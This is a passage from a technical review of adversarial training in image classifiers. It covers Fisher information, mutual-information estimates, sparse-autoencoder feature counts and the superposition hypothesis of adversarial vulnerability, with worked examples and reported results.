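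They also proved a result that helps explain the lower gains. It assumes that the budget is too small to switch any ReLU unit on or off, and that the attack maximises the distance between the clean and attacked scores. In the limit of very large attack steps, adversarial training is then equivalent to penalising the largest gain from input to scores. Real attacks switch units, so the equivalence is only approximate for them.

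Results on MNIST are less consistent. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) found that adversarial training lowered the average size of the network's Jacobian on perturbed images. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) found that the largest gain from the input to the third layer was not particularly small in a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. That network was also less robust in the paper's evaluation, which used a different kind of attack. The largest gain measures the response to ℓ2 changes, so a network trained against ℓ∞ changes is an awkward test case.

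Adversarial training also changes which distortions a network responds to. Feather and colleagues took standard and adversarially trained versions of two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and searched for the two distortions that best separated them. The networks split by training method rather than architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth colour changes and shading around edges. When the comparison instead included networks trained on images with altered textures, the split followed architecture. Overall scale cancels out of these comparisons, so they show a change in the pattern of sensitivity, not a fall in total sensitivity.

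### Does adversarial training reduce information?

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, claim that adversarial training lowers the Fisher information of a representation about its input. Among all input perturbations of length ε, the largest KL divergence in the representation is about ε²λ₁/2, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information. Adversarial training keeps the network stable under the worst perturbation, so they conclude that it acts as a penalty on λ₁.

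Adversarial training penalises changes in the output, but the representation can also move in directions that the last layer ignores, so a stable output does not guarantee a stable representation. Terzi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, total sensitivity cannot increase through that layer, which means a stable representation gives a stable output. Measurements by Roth and colleagues support the step from stable output to stable representation for one kind of network, but do not prove it in general.

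A layer's worst-case sensitivity can fall without the layer carrying less information about its input. The formula Terzi and colleagues use for information depends on the determinant of the Fisher matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. Worst-case sensitivity depends only on the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues change from 9 and 1 to 3 and 3, the largest falls by two thirds but the product remains 9.

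In Terzi and colleagues' account, the noise comes from training. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights from small random batches, which makes the weights jitter, and the classifier cannot rely on details that this jitter destroys. They call the remaining information "effective information". It depends on the Jacobian and on how much noise the weights can tolerate.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with increasing attack budgets and found that the weights tolerated more noise as the budget grew, which corresponds to lower Fisher information in the weights. They derived the fall in the activations' Fisher information analytically and did not measure it. The formula linking Fisher information in the weights to that in the activations also contains the Jacobian, so a rise in one factor could offset a fall in the other.

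### Transfer to other tasks

Terzi and colleagues reasoned that if robust representations preserve details irrelevant to the original task, those details should help with other tasks. They took ResNet-50 networks trained with and without attacks, where the attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 1 for CIFAR and 3 for ImageNet. They then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier, and the normalisation layer just before it, on a different dataset. The table gives some of the results. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

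| Original dataset | New dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 35.76% | 44.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 64.17% | 88.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.18% | 74.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 55.60% | 70.61% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.72% | 93.78% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 50.46% | 76.90% |
| ImageNet | Birds | 53.58% | 35.91% |
| ImageNet | Dogs | 88.39% | 66.25% |

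Adversarial training helped most when the new images looked unlike the training images. Among networks trained on ImageNet, adversarially trained ones transferred better than standard ones to both CIFAR datasets, MNIST, SVHN and a dataset of clothing, but worse to aircraft, birds, cars, dogs, flowers and indoor scenes. The dog photographs come from ImageNet itself, so the 22-point loss there gives an idea of how much accuracy adversarial training sacrifices on images close to the original task. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were transferred to similar pictures from ImageNet, the standard network reached 84% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 80%.

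Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers also retrained the network's normalisation layers, which scale and shift each channel. All other weights in the feature extractor stayed frozen. The advantage shrank from 26.4 points to 0.9 in moving from ImageNet to SVHN, and from 23.9 points to 0.2 in moving from CIFAR-10 to MNIST. The standard network's filters could evidently still detect the necessary details after some rescaling. The linear results therefore show how accessible information is in the last layer, but are weak evidence of how much information the network has lost.

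### Why robust representations can still be inverted

Researchers can reconstruct a recognisable picture from a robust network's representation, even when the picture is unlike the training data. They start from random noise and use gradient descent to change it until its representation matches that of the original picture. These reconstructions seem to contradict the claim that adversarial training removes information about the input.

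Terzi and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing what the exact activations contain from what the classifier can use. Suppose an activation is 0.001 times some input value. Without noise, multiplying it by 1,000 recovers the value exactly, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide it. Inversion uses the exact activations, whereas the classifier learned while its weights were fluctuating. To visualize what the classifier can use, the researchers add noise to the weights before computing the target representation, then reconstruct an image from it.

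The quality of a reconstruction also depends on the search. Terzi and colleagues found that an intermediate training budget gave the best reconstructions. With smaller budgets the network was too irregular for gradient descent to find a good match, and with larger ones details started to vanish. Adding noise to the weights once, at the start, shortened the search from about 8,000 iterations to roughly 200. A reconstruction from a standard network may therefore be poor because the search failed, even if the layer carries the information.

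### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

The mutual information between an input X and a layer's activations T is

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X)

where H(T | X) is the entropy that remains in the activations once the input is known. For the random unit at the start of this section, both terms are 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. Now suppose there are four equally likely images, and a unit outputs 1 for two of them and 0 for the others. Its mutual information with the input is 1 bit, half of the 2 bits needed to identify the image.

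The information bottleneck is a theory of what a layer should keep and discard. With Y as the label, the ideal layer minimises

−I(T; Y) + β I(T; X)

where β sets the price of keeping information about the input. Such a layer keeps what helps to predict the label and drops the rest, such as an irrelevant background. If adversarial training pushes a network towards this ideal, an attacker has fewer irrelevant details to exploit. Supporters of the theory pointed to experiments in which the estimated I(X; T) fell during ordinary training, an effect known as compression.

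The true mutual information in those networks could not have fallen. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network with continuous inputs and continuous activation functions has infinite mutual information, because a real-valued activation can encode the input in infinitely many decimal places. For a finite dataset, the mutual information equals the dataset's entropy whenever each input produces different activations. With strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, this happens for almost any weights. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information is ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats (units based on natural logarithms), before, during and after training.

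Estimates made by binning a layer's activations change during training. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed these estimates with different bin widths and got different curves, which approached the constant 8.3 as the bins shrank. They concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering. As training draws the activations for images of the same class together, more of them land in the same bins and the estimate falls.

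Adding noise inside the network makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single tanh neuron that receives four inputs, three from one class and one from the other. If the noise is small compared with the gaps between the four outputs, the mutual information is close to ln 4, or 1.39 nats. When training merges the three outputs of the same class, the mutual information drops to about 0.56 nats. With stronger noise, those three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, so the mutual information only rises as the two classes separate. The same training run can therefore appear to compress its input or not, depending on the amount of noise.

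Saxe and colleagues (2018) had questioned compression on other grounds. *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) summarises their finding that compression depends mainly on the activation function and appears with functions that saturate at both ends, such as tanh. Goldfeld and colleagues disagreed in part, and built a small network that compressed even with a non-saturating function. But both groups doubted that good generalisation requires compression. When Goldfeld and colleagues removed compression in one experiment by penalising the weights, test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty.

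Estimation is still hard with noise, because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of units. For a network with at most ten units in any hidden layer, theory guaranteed an error within about 0.8 nats only with 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. Binning also worked poorly on a convolutional network for MNIST. Even with two bins per unit, the estimate stayed near ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, in every layer throughout training, because nearly all 10,000 images had their own combination of bins.

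### Mutual information in adversarially trained networks

Zhang, Qian and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training using LeNet-5 on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. They trained the networks for 200 epochs, with seven-step PGD for adversarial training, and used 5,000 images to estimate mutual information in five layers. On both clean and attacked images, the estimates rose later and ended lower for the adversarially trained networks. There was almost no compression. The researchers concluded that adversarially trained networks extract less information from the input.

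Their main estimator adds Gaussian noise to a layer for the measurement only. For N images with activations t₁ to t_N, it computes

Î(X; T) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log [ (1/N) Σₖ exp( −‖tⱼ − tₖ‖² / (2γσ²) ) ]

The formula gives a lower bound when γ is 4 and an upper bound when γ is 1. It uses only the distances between activations. As Zhang, Qian and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate therefore describes the geometry of the layer, and is low when representations lie close together and high when they are far apart.

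Distances between activations depend on the activations' scale. For two images whose activations are a distance of 1 apart, with unit noise, the upper bound is 0.22 nats. Multiplying all the activations by 10 raises the bound to 0.69 nats, the maximum for two images, even if the next layer reverses the scaling. The lower estimates after adversarial training could therefore reflect tighter clusters, weaker separation between classes or smaller activations. They support the claim that images lie closer together relative to the chosen noise, but not the claim that the network has discarded more of the input.

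A basic rule of information theory is that information about the input cannot increase from layer to layer when each layer depends only on the one before it. The measurements by Zhang, Qian and colleagues did not always follow this rule, possibly because of how they add noise. They add it to each layer separately and never pass it on, so the noisy version of a later layer is not computed from the noisy version of an earlier one. Goldfeld and colleagues avoid this by making the noise part of the network.

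The comparison also does not establish a relation with attack success, because it covers only two training methods on each dataset. However, *InfoAT* (2022) reports that individual images with high mutual information are easier to attack, and uses this finding in a defence.

Comparisons within one trained network are more convincing, because its weights stay fixed. Zhang, Qian and colleagues cut images into patches and shuffled them, which mainly destroys shape, or increased the images' saturation, which mainly removes texture. In the last layer of the adversarially trained networks, the estimated information fell as the patches got smaller but only slightly as saturation increased. They took this as a sign that these networks rely more on shape. But small patches also damage texture, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of shape and texture.

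## Counting the features a layer uses

An estimate of mutual information may show that a layer's activations distinguish a thousand photographs, but not whether the layer uses ten or ten thousand properties of the images to do so. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) propose a way to count those properties. They train a second network to split a layer's activations into features, then apply the entropy formula to the features' shares of the total activation. Adversarial training raised the count in some of their classifiers and lowered it in others.

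### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents, such as fur or a vertical edge. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, so counting active neurons does not give the number of features. Researchers instead look for features in combinations of neurons.

A layer with N neurons produces N activations for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. Researchers usually assume that each feature is a direction in this space. The layer's activations are then a sum of arrows, one for each feature present, with longer arrows for stronger features. Two neurons whose activations can be negative could represent four features this way, with arrows pointing to (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

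This works as long as only one of the four is present at a time. If the features at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) occur together at equal strength, they cancel and the activations contain no trace of either. In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Interference is the error that one feature causes when a later layer reads another. It stays manageable if features are sparse, meaning most are absent from most inputs.

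### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody knows in advance which directions a trained network uses. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) treats the search for them as a sparse coding problem, in which the aim is to write each set of activations as a sum of only a few directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this. For a layer's activations x, the version that Bereska and colleagues use computes D feature activations z and a reconstruction x′:

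z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Wᵀz

Each row of W is the direction of one feature, and the D directions together form the dictionary. D is usually larger than N. Many other SAEs learn separate matrices for the two steps.

To train the SAE, researchers run the original network on many inputs with its weights fixed and record the layer's activations. Gradient descent then adjusts W and b to lower the loss

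‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term, the ℓ1 penalty, is the total feature activation multiplied by λ. Without this penalty, an SAE with 2N features could reconstruct the layer perfectly by copying the positive and negative parts of each neuron's activation, which would reveal nothing new about the layer.

The penalty also distorts the activations. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and, with all other features held fixed, an activation of a would give the best reconstruction. At activation z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz plus a constant, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.1, activations of 1 and 0.1 become 0.95 and 0.05, and the weaker feature's share of the total falls from 9% to 5%. Bereska and colleagues interpret a feature's activation as its contribution to the reconstruction. That is roughly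 right for strong features, but the penalty shrinks weak activations by a larger fraction and sets the weakest to zero.

The L1 penalty can also make an SAE merge features. If two features at right angles always occur together at strength 1, representing them separately adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at a strength of √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The SAE may therefore learn one feature where the network has two.

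### From activations to effective features

Bereska and colleagues run the trained SAE on a set of inputs and add up each feature's activation over all of them. Dividing by the total for all features gives feature i's share:

pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼₛ|

where s runs over the inputs. The shares are non-negative and sum to one, so the entropy formula applies without any of the repairs that raw activations require. If H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, in natural logarithms, the remaining steps are

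F = e^H

ψ = F/N

F is the number of effective features, and ψ is the number per neuron. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as ψ greater than 1.

Suppose four features have total activations of 40, 20, 10 and 10. Their shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, H is 1.21 and F is 3.36. In a layer of two neurons, the ratio is 1.68. F would be 4 if the four features had equal shares, and 1 if one of them had all the activation. F is the number of equally used features that would have the same entropy.

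F cannot exceed the size of the dictionary. In their adversarial training experiments, Bereska and colleagues gave each dictionary four times as many features as the layer had neurons, so the ratio of F to neurons could not exceed 4.

F sums activations over inputs before taking the entropy, so it describes how a layer is used across a whole dataset. If each of 100 images activates a different single feature with equal strength, the entropy for each image alone is zero, but F for the whole set is 100. The sum also combines frequency with strength, so a feature with an activation of 10 on 1% of inputs has the same share as one with an activation of 1 on 10% of them.

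### Hill numbers and the participation ratio

The exponential of the entropy is one of several ways to turn shares into a count. Ecologists face the same problem when they ask how many species a forest has if a few common ones make up most of the trees. They use Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) defines for an order q as

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

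Order 0 is the number of types with a non-zero share. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches e^H. Order 2 is 1/Σpᵢ², which physicists and neuroscientists call the participation ratio. Higher orders give more weight to dominant types. The effective rank of a covariance matrix is the order-1 Hill number of its eigenvalues' shares.

When all shares are equal, every order gives the same answer. When they are unequal, the choice of order can reverse a comparison, as it does for these two layers:

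| Order | Measure | One feature at 0.5, fifty at 0.01 | Eight equal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain count | 51 | 8 |
| 1 | e^H | 14.1 | 8 |
| 2 | Participation ratio | 3.9 | 8 |
| Infinite | 1 / largest share | 2 | 8 |

The uneven layer uses nearly twice as many features as the even one when measured by e^H, but about half as many when measured by the participation ratio. If adversarial training turned one layer into the other, the feature count would rise by one measure and fall by the other.

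One argument for order 1 is a proof, cited in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), that under a set of axioms only e^H separates the diversity of a grouped population into independent parts within and between the groups. Bereska and colleagues also appeal to axioms, but several of those they list do not favour e^H over the participation ratio, whose logarithm also adds up over independent sets of features, changes smoothly with the shares and is highest when they are equal. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of these measures, warns against attaching too much importance to any single number. Reporting orders 0, 1 and 2 together would take almost no extra computation and would show whether a change in F came from common features or from a long tail of rare ones.

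Hill numbers of every order count nearly identical features separately, because they treat all features as completely dissimilar. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this among their weaknesses. In the four-feature example, if the SAE splits the largest feature into two near-copies with shares of 0.25 each, F rises from 3.36 to 4.76 although the network hasn't changed. Splitting every feature in half doubles F.

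### Validation on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models in which they could inspect the superposition directly. Each model had to reconstruct 20 input features after compressing them into five neurons. The features differed in importance, and the probability that a feature was absent ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models. When features were absent more often, a model could fit more of them into the five neurons.

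The researchers calculated reference values from the toy models' weights. They then recorded 10,000 sets of activations from each model, trained an SAE with 40 features and λ = 0.1, and calculated the measure from the SAE's outputs alone. The results had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. An older measure based on the size of the weights worked well on the toy models' weights but failed on the SAE's weights, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

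The correlation supports using F to rank networks. It is weaker evidence that the absolute count is right, because a measure that always gave double the true count would correlate just as well. The test also favours the method, because the toy models store features as directions by construction and a classifier trained on photographs may not.

### Dictionary size, penalty and scale

If a larger dictionary always revealed more features, F would depend more on the SAE than on the network. To check this, Bereska and colleagues used a small network with 64 hidden neurons. It received three groups of four bits and a signal selecting one group, and had to determine whether that group contained an odd number of ones. They trained SAEs on it with dictionaries ranging from half to 16 times the layer's width.

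With λ at 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, though at λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. With λ = 0.01, F kept rising over the whole range, which the researchers attribute to the SAE splitting single features into finer ones. F therefore converged only within a range of penalties, and that range was measured in one small network on an artificial task. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found no natural stopping point for dictionary size in language models. Small dictionaries missed information that larger ones captured, while many features in larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones.

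The penalty also makes F depend on the scale of the activations. Dividing by the total removes the effect of scale from the shares, but scale still affects how the SAE trains. If a layer's activations become ten times larger, the squared reconstruction error for the same relative fit grows a hundredfold, while the penalty grows only tenfold. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 then has the effect that 0.01 had before. In the parity network, the choice between these two values determined whether the count levelled off.

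A ReLU network can be rescaled this way without changing its outputs or which attacks succeed against it. Dividing the activations by their typical size before training the SAE would correct for rescaling of a whole layer, and scaling each neuron to unit variance would correct for rescaling of single neurons. The SAE settings Bereska and colleagues list for their robustness experiments fix λ at 0.1 and include neither step. If adversarial training changes the size of a layer's activations, part of a change in F could come from the penalty.

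### Convolutional layers

Each channel of a convolutional layer has one activation for every position in the image. Bereska and colleagues treat each position as a separate input to the SAE, consisting of the N channels' activations at that position. They compute each feature's total by summing over all positions in all images, so an edge detector that responds in a hundred places counts as one feature.

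This choice gives more weight to features that cover a large area. If a grass texture activates one feature at 500 positions and an eye activates another at five, with equal strength, the grass feature's share is 100 times larger, even though the eye may affect the classifier's output far more. A change in F after adversarial training could therefore come from background features as easily as from those that determine the label.

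### The limit of the covariance spectrum

The covariance spectrum can be computed without training a second network, but it can't count the features of a layer in superposition. A covariance matrix for N neurons has only N eigenvalues, so its effective rank cannot exceed N, while superposition lets the layer represent more than N features.

Suppose each feature in the two-neuron layer with four features occurs alone, equally often and at strength 1. Each neuron then has a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is zero, so the effective rank is 2. An SAE that finds the four directions gives each a share of 0.25, so F is 4 and the ratio is 2.

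Bereska and colleagues first tried to use the eigenvalues of a matrix recording which SAE features occur together to detect features that the SAE had split. They gave up because they expected the rank of that matrix to be at most N as well. That limit holds when each feature's activation is a linear function of the layer, but an SAE applies a ReLU, so the rank can exceed N. In the example, the layer has two neurons, but the covariance matrix of the four SAE outputs has rank 3. The idea may deserve another attempt.

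### Is F a number of neurons?

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the observed features without interference. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem. If a source emits a long series of independent symbols with entropy H, an encoder can store them without loss in about H bits per symbol, and no encoder can use fewer on average. For symbols with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 reach the limit of 1.75 bits. An alphabet of 2^1.75, or about 3.36, equally likely symbols would have the same entropy.

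The theorem sets a minimum number of bits, not neurons, so one neuron with four distinguishable output levels could identify any of the four symbols. A layer also differs from Shannon's source because it can represent several features at once and at different strengths. The shares p are portions of the total activation, not the probabilities that a source emits each symbol.

Fewer than F neurons can be enough to represent the features. In the two-neuron layer, F is 4, and four ReLU units, each pointing along one feature, can recover all the features perfectly as long as only one occurs at a time. For example, a feature at (1, 0) with strength 1 gives 1 in its own unit, 0 in the two at right angles and −1 in the opposite one, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

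F neurons can also be too few to recover every feature. The layer with one feature at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01 has an F of 14.1, but if all 51 features vary independently on every input, a linear readout needs at least 51 neurons to recover them.

The number of neurons a layer needs depends on how many features are active at once and on how later layers read them, and F doesn't account for either. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, start from the classical result that a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if at most k of m features are active at a time and the decoder can be non-linear. For 1,000 equally used features, F is 1,000 whatever k is, but k log(m/k) is about 7 when k is 1 and about 230 when k is 100.

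Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs more neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number grows roughly with k², apart from logarithmic factors, if a single linear map has to read every possible combination of k features with a small error. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) attributes the error to overlap between features. A linear decoder measures how far the activations point along each feature's direction, so the overlap can distort the estimate for an active feature or make an absent one appear active. Making all the activations larger does not help, because it magnifies the signal and the interference equally.

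One experiment does fit the literal reading of F. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence and compressed their internal activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. F was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. Once the number of dimensions fell to F, further compression also lowered F, and eventually the networks failed at the task. The researchers think these tasks use most of their features on every input. That would leave little of the sparsity that superposition relies on, so the numbers of features and neurons should be roughly equal. Image classifiers may use a much smaller share of their features on each input.

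Bereska and colleagues recommend using F for comparisons rather than as a literal count, since its absolute value changes with the SAE. They used it this way to study dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With the same SAE settings throughout, F fell by up to half as the dropout rate rose. They suggest that features had to spread over several neurons to withstand dropout, which left room for fewer features.

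### Agreement between sparse autoencoders

Comparisons also require SAEs that behave consistently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each SAE's features to the other's so that the directions were as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity with its match was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (A cosine similarity of 1 means identical directions, and 0 means a right angle.) Only 42% of features were shared for a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. The shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

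How consistently features reappear across random seeds depends heavily on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several types on one layer of GPT-2, using different seeds. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using an ℓ1 penalty. With 64 active features per token (a word or part of a word), 52% of their features were stable and 10% were unstable. For SAEs with ReLU and an ℓ1 penalty, the kind that Bereska and colleagues use, 81% were stable and 0.3% were unstable at a similar sparsity. But these SAEs captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

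F depends only on the shares, so two SAEs could find different features and still give the same F. Some results from Gerasimov and colleagues make this plausible. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them did little damage to the reconstruction. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, as if each SAE had divided that region differently. Retraining the SAE with several seeds and reporting the spread in F would test this directly. Bereska and colleagues did so on the parity task, with three to five SAEs for each setting.

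An SAE can reconstruct activations well even though its features would still change with more training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data for SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. But only 28% of the features of a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens matched those of the fully trained one, by the strict criterion Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million tokens, 47% matched.

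The same experiments indicate how sensitive feature counts are to the penalty. For a ReLU SAE with 16,384 features, raising λ by 25%, from 0.012 to 0.015, lowered the average number of features active on a token by 29%, from about 1,290 to 914, even though the network itself had not changed. F may respond less strongly than this plain count for single tokens because it gives little weight to weak features.

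## Whether overlapping features make networks vulnerable

A layer that stores more features than it has neurons must let them overlap, and an attacker may be able to take advantage of that. This is the superposition hypothesis of adversarial vulnerability, and it gives researchers a reason to expect that counting features will tell them something about robustness. The argument runs as follows:

1. Networks represent more features than they have neurons.
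2. Overlapping features interfere, so changing one shifts the readout of others.
3. Attackers exploit the interference by making many small changes that add up in the feature they want to alter.
4. Adversarial training should therefore reduce superposition.

A network does not strictly have to lose features to become robust. It could keep them all and arrange them so that the overlaps do less damage, or make its early layers less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Even if adversarial training does reduce superposition, that would not show that overlap caused the network's original weakness, because the training may reduce superposition by making some features useless.

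### How overlap helps an attacker

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explored the hypothesis in networks small enough to inspect completely. A toy model compresses m input features x into n activations h, with n smaller than m, and then tries to recover the features:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. If these directions have length 1, the readout of a feature is its own value plus an error from every other feature, equal to that feature's value times the overlap between the two directions. On ordinary inputs, these errors are small because few features are active at once, and a negative bias b removes many of them. But an attacker can change every feature at once, in a combination that never occurs in the data.

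Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. Spending the whole budget on the target shifts its readout by ε. Spreading it over the other features, at ε/10 each, also shifts the readout by 100 × 0.1 × ε/10 = ε, even though the target itself hasn't changed. The best mixture of the two shifts it by about 1.41ε. In general, the largest possible shift is

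ε · √(1 + Σ cᵢ²)

where the cᵢ are the overlaps with the other features. When m directions of length 1 spread evenly over n neurons, the sum under the root equals m/n, the number of features per neuron. Leaving aside the ReLU and the bias, the largest squared error an attacker can cause in one feature then grows in proportion to the number of features per neuron.

The measurements match this calculation. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust networks would perform worse, because they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. They also acknowledged compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

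### The toy-model correlation of 0.99

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments with 30 toy models, each compressing 100 equally important features into 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition by lowering the probability that a feature is present in an input from 1.0 to 0.1, since a model can store more features when each is rarer. They measured features per dimension by summing the squared entries of W and dividing by the number of hidden units. Each feature that the model has learned to represent has a length of about 1, so the sum approximates the number of represented features.

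Features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability, which here means reconstruction error under attack relative to a model without superposition, not misclassification. The figure comes from a replication in the appendix that uses the original attack of Elhage and colleagues, which calculates the best way to disturb each output feature and keeps the worst case. Both quantities therefore depend on the same matrix W, and the formula above shows why they should move together. The correlation confirms the geometry but provides little evidence about the attacks that people run on image classifiers.

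The main experiments used a more ordinary attack, which adds a little noise and then takes one gradient step to raise the total reconstruction error. The attack could change the input by at most 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability again rose with superposition overall, but dropped sharply when the features formed opposite pairs. In this antipodal arrangement, two features share each neuron, but each feature overlaps with only one other, and the ReLU removes the negative readout. Two models with similar feature counts can therefore differ in robustness because their features overlap differently.

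Making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the model. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs cannot explain why sparser models were more vulnerable, because it should make them look more robust: an attack can pass through fewer active ReLUs. They also adversarially trained new models on the same range of data, computing half of the loss on attacked inputs. These models had fewer features per dimension than ordinary models at the same sparsity. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one.

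As predicted, adversarial training reduced superposition, at least in these models, which only compress and reconstruct their inputs. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so counting features doesn't capture everything that adversarial training changed.

### Whether attackers exploit interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for the premise that attackers exploit interference. It uses a synthetic task in which each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m activations and reads k class scores from them. The correct label can be recomputed after an attack, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes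 the network's prediction but not the correct label.

When the network had as many activations as classes, each class had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The researchers made 1,000 attack attempts at each budget they tested, and all failed. With the number of activations fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes, though adding classes also narrows the gap between the highest and second-highest totals. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because they change the overlap directly.

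The study also derives the best direction for an attack that moves an input from class s to class t:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ compresses the input and w_s and w_t are the weights that read out the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity with this direction of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is less informative than it looks. The formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree closely in any linear network, with or without overlap.

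Attacks that transfer between networks are a better test. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. When correlations were strong across all classes, separately trained networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of successful attacks on one network also worked on another. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements differed and only 5% of successful attacks transferred.

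They then trained vision transformers, a kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. From the overlaps between the classes' weights, they predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured shifts was 0.89 with 2 units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with 10. Part of the 0.89 correlation results from the design, because with 2 units all ten scores depend on the same two numbers. The narrower layer also reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 89.3% to 58.7%.

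The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The final hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units, far more than ten classes need for separate directions, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers with standard training have almost no robustness. Their class directions may still overlap if training leaves most of the available dimensions unused. In transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) concentrated 95% of the variance in 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation between predicted and measured shifts rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

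Overlap may also be one case of a broader problem. Barsbey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, link vulnerability to structured compressibility, roughly how easily a network can be shrunk by removing whole units or directions. They found that the resulting weaknesses persist under adversarial training. If so, adversarial training can make a network more robust without removing the structure that made it vulnerable.

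### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that superposition falls in the toy models because adversarial training teaches the network to ignore features that help on clean inputs but are so weak that an attacker can easily erase or imitate them. On this account, the network then has fewer features to store, so they overlap less.

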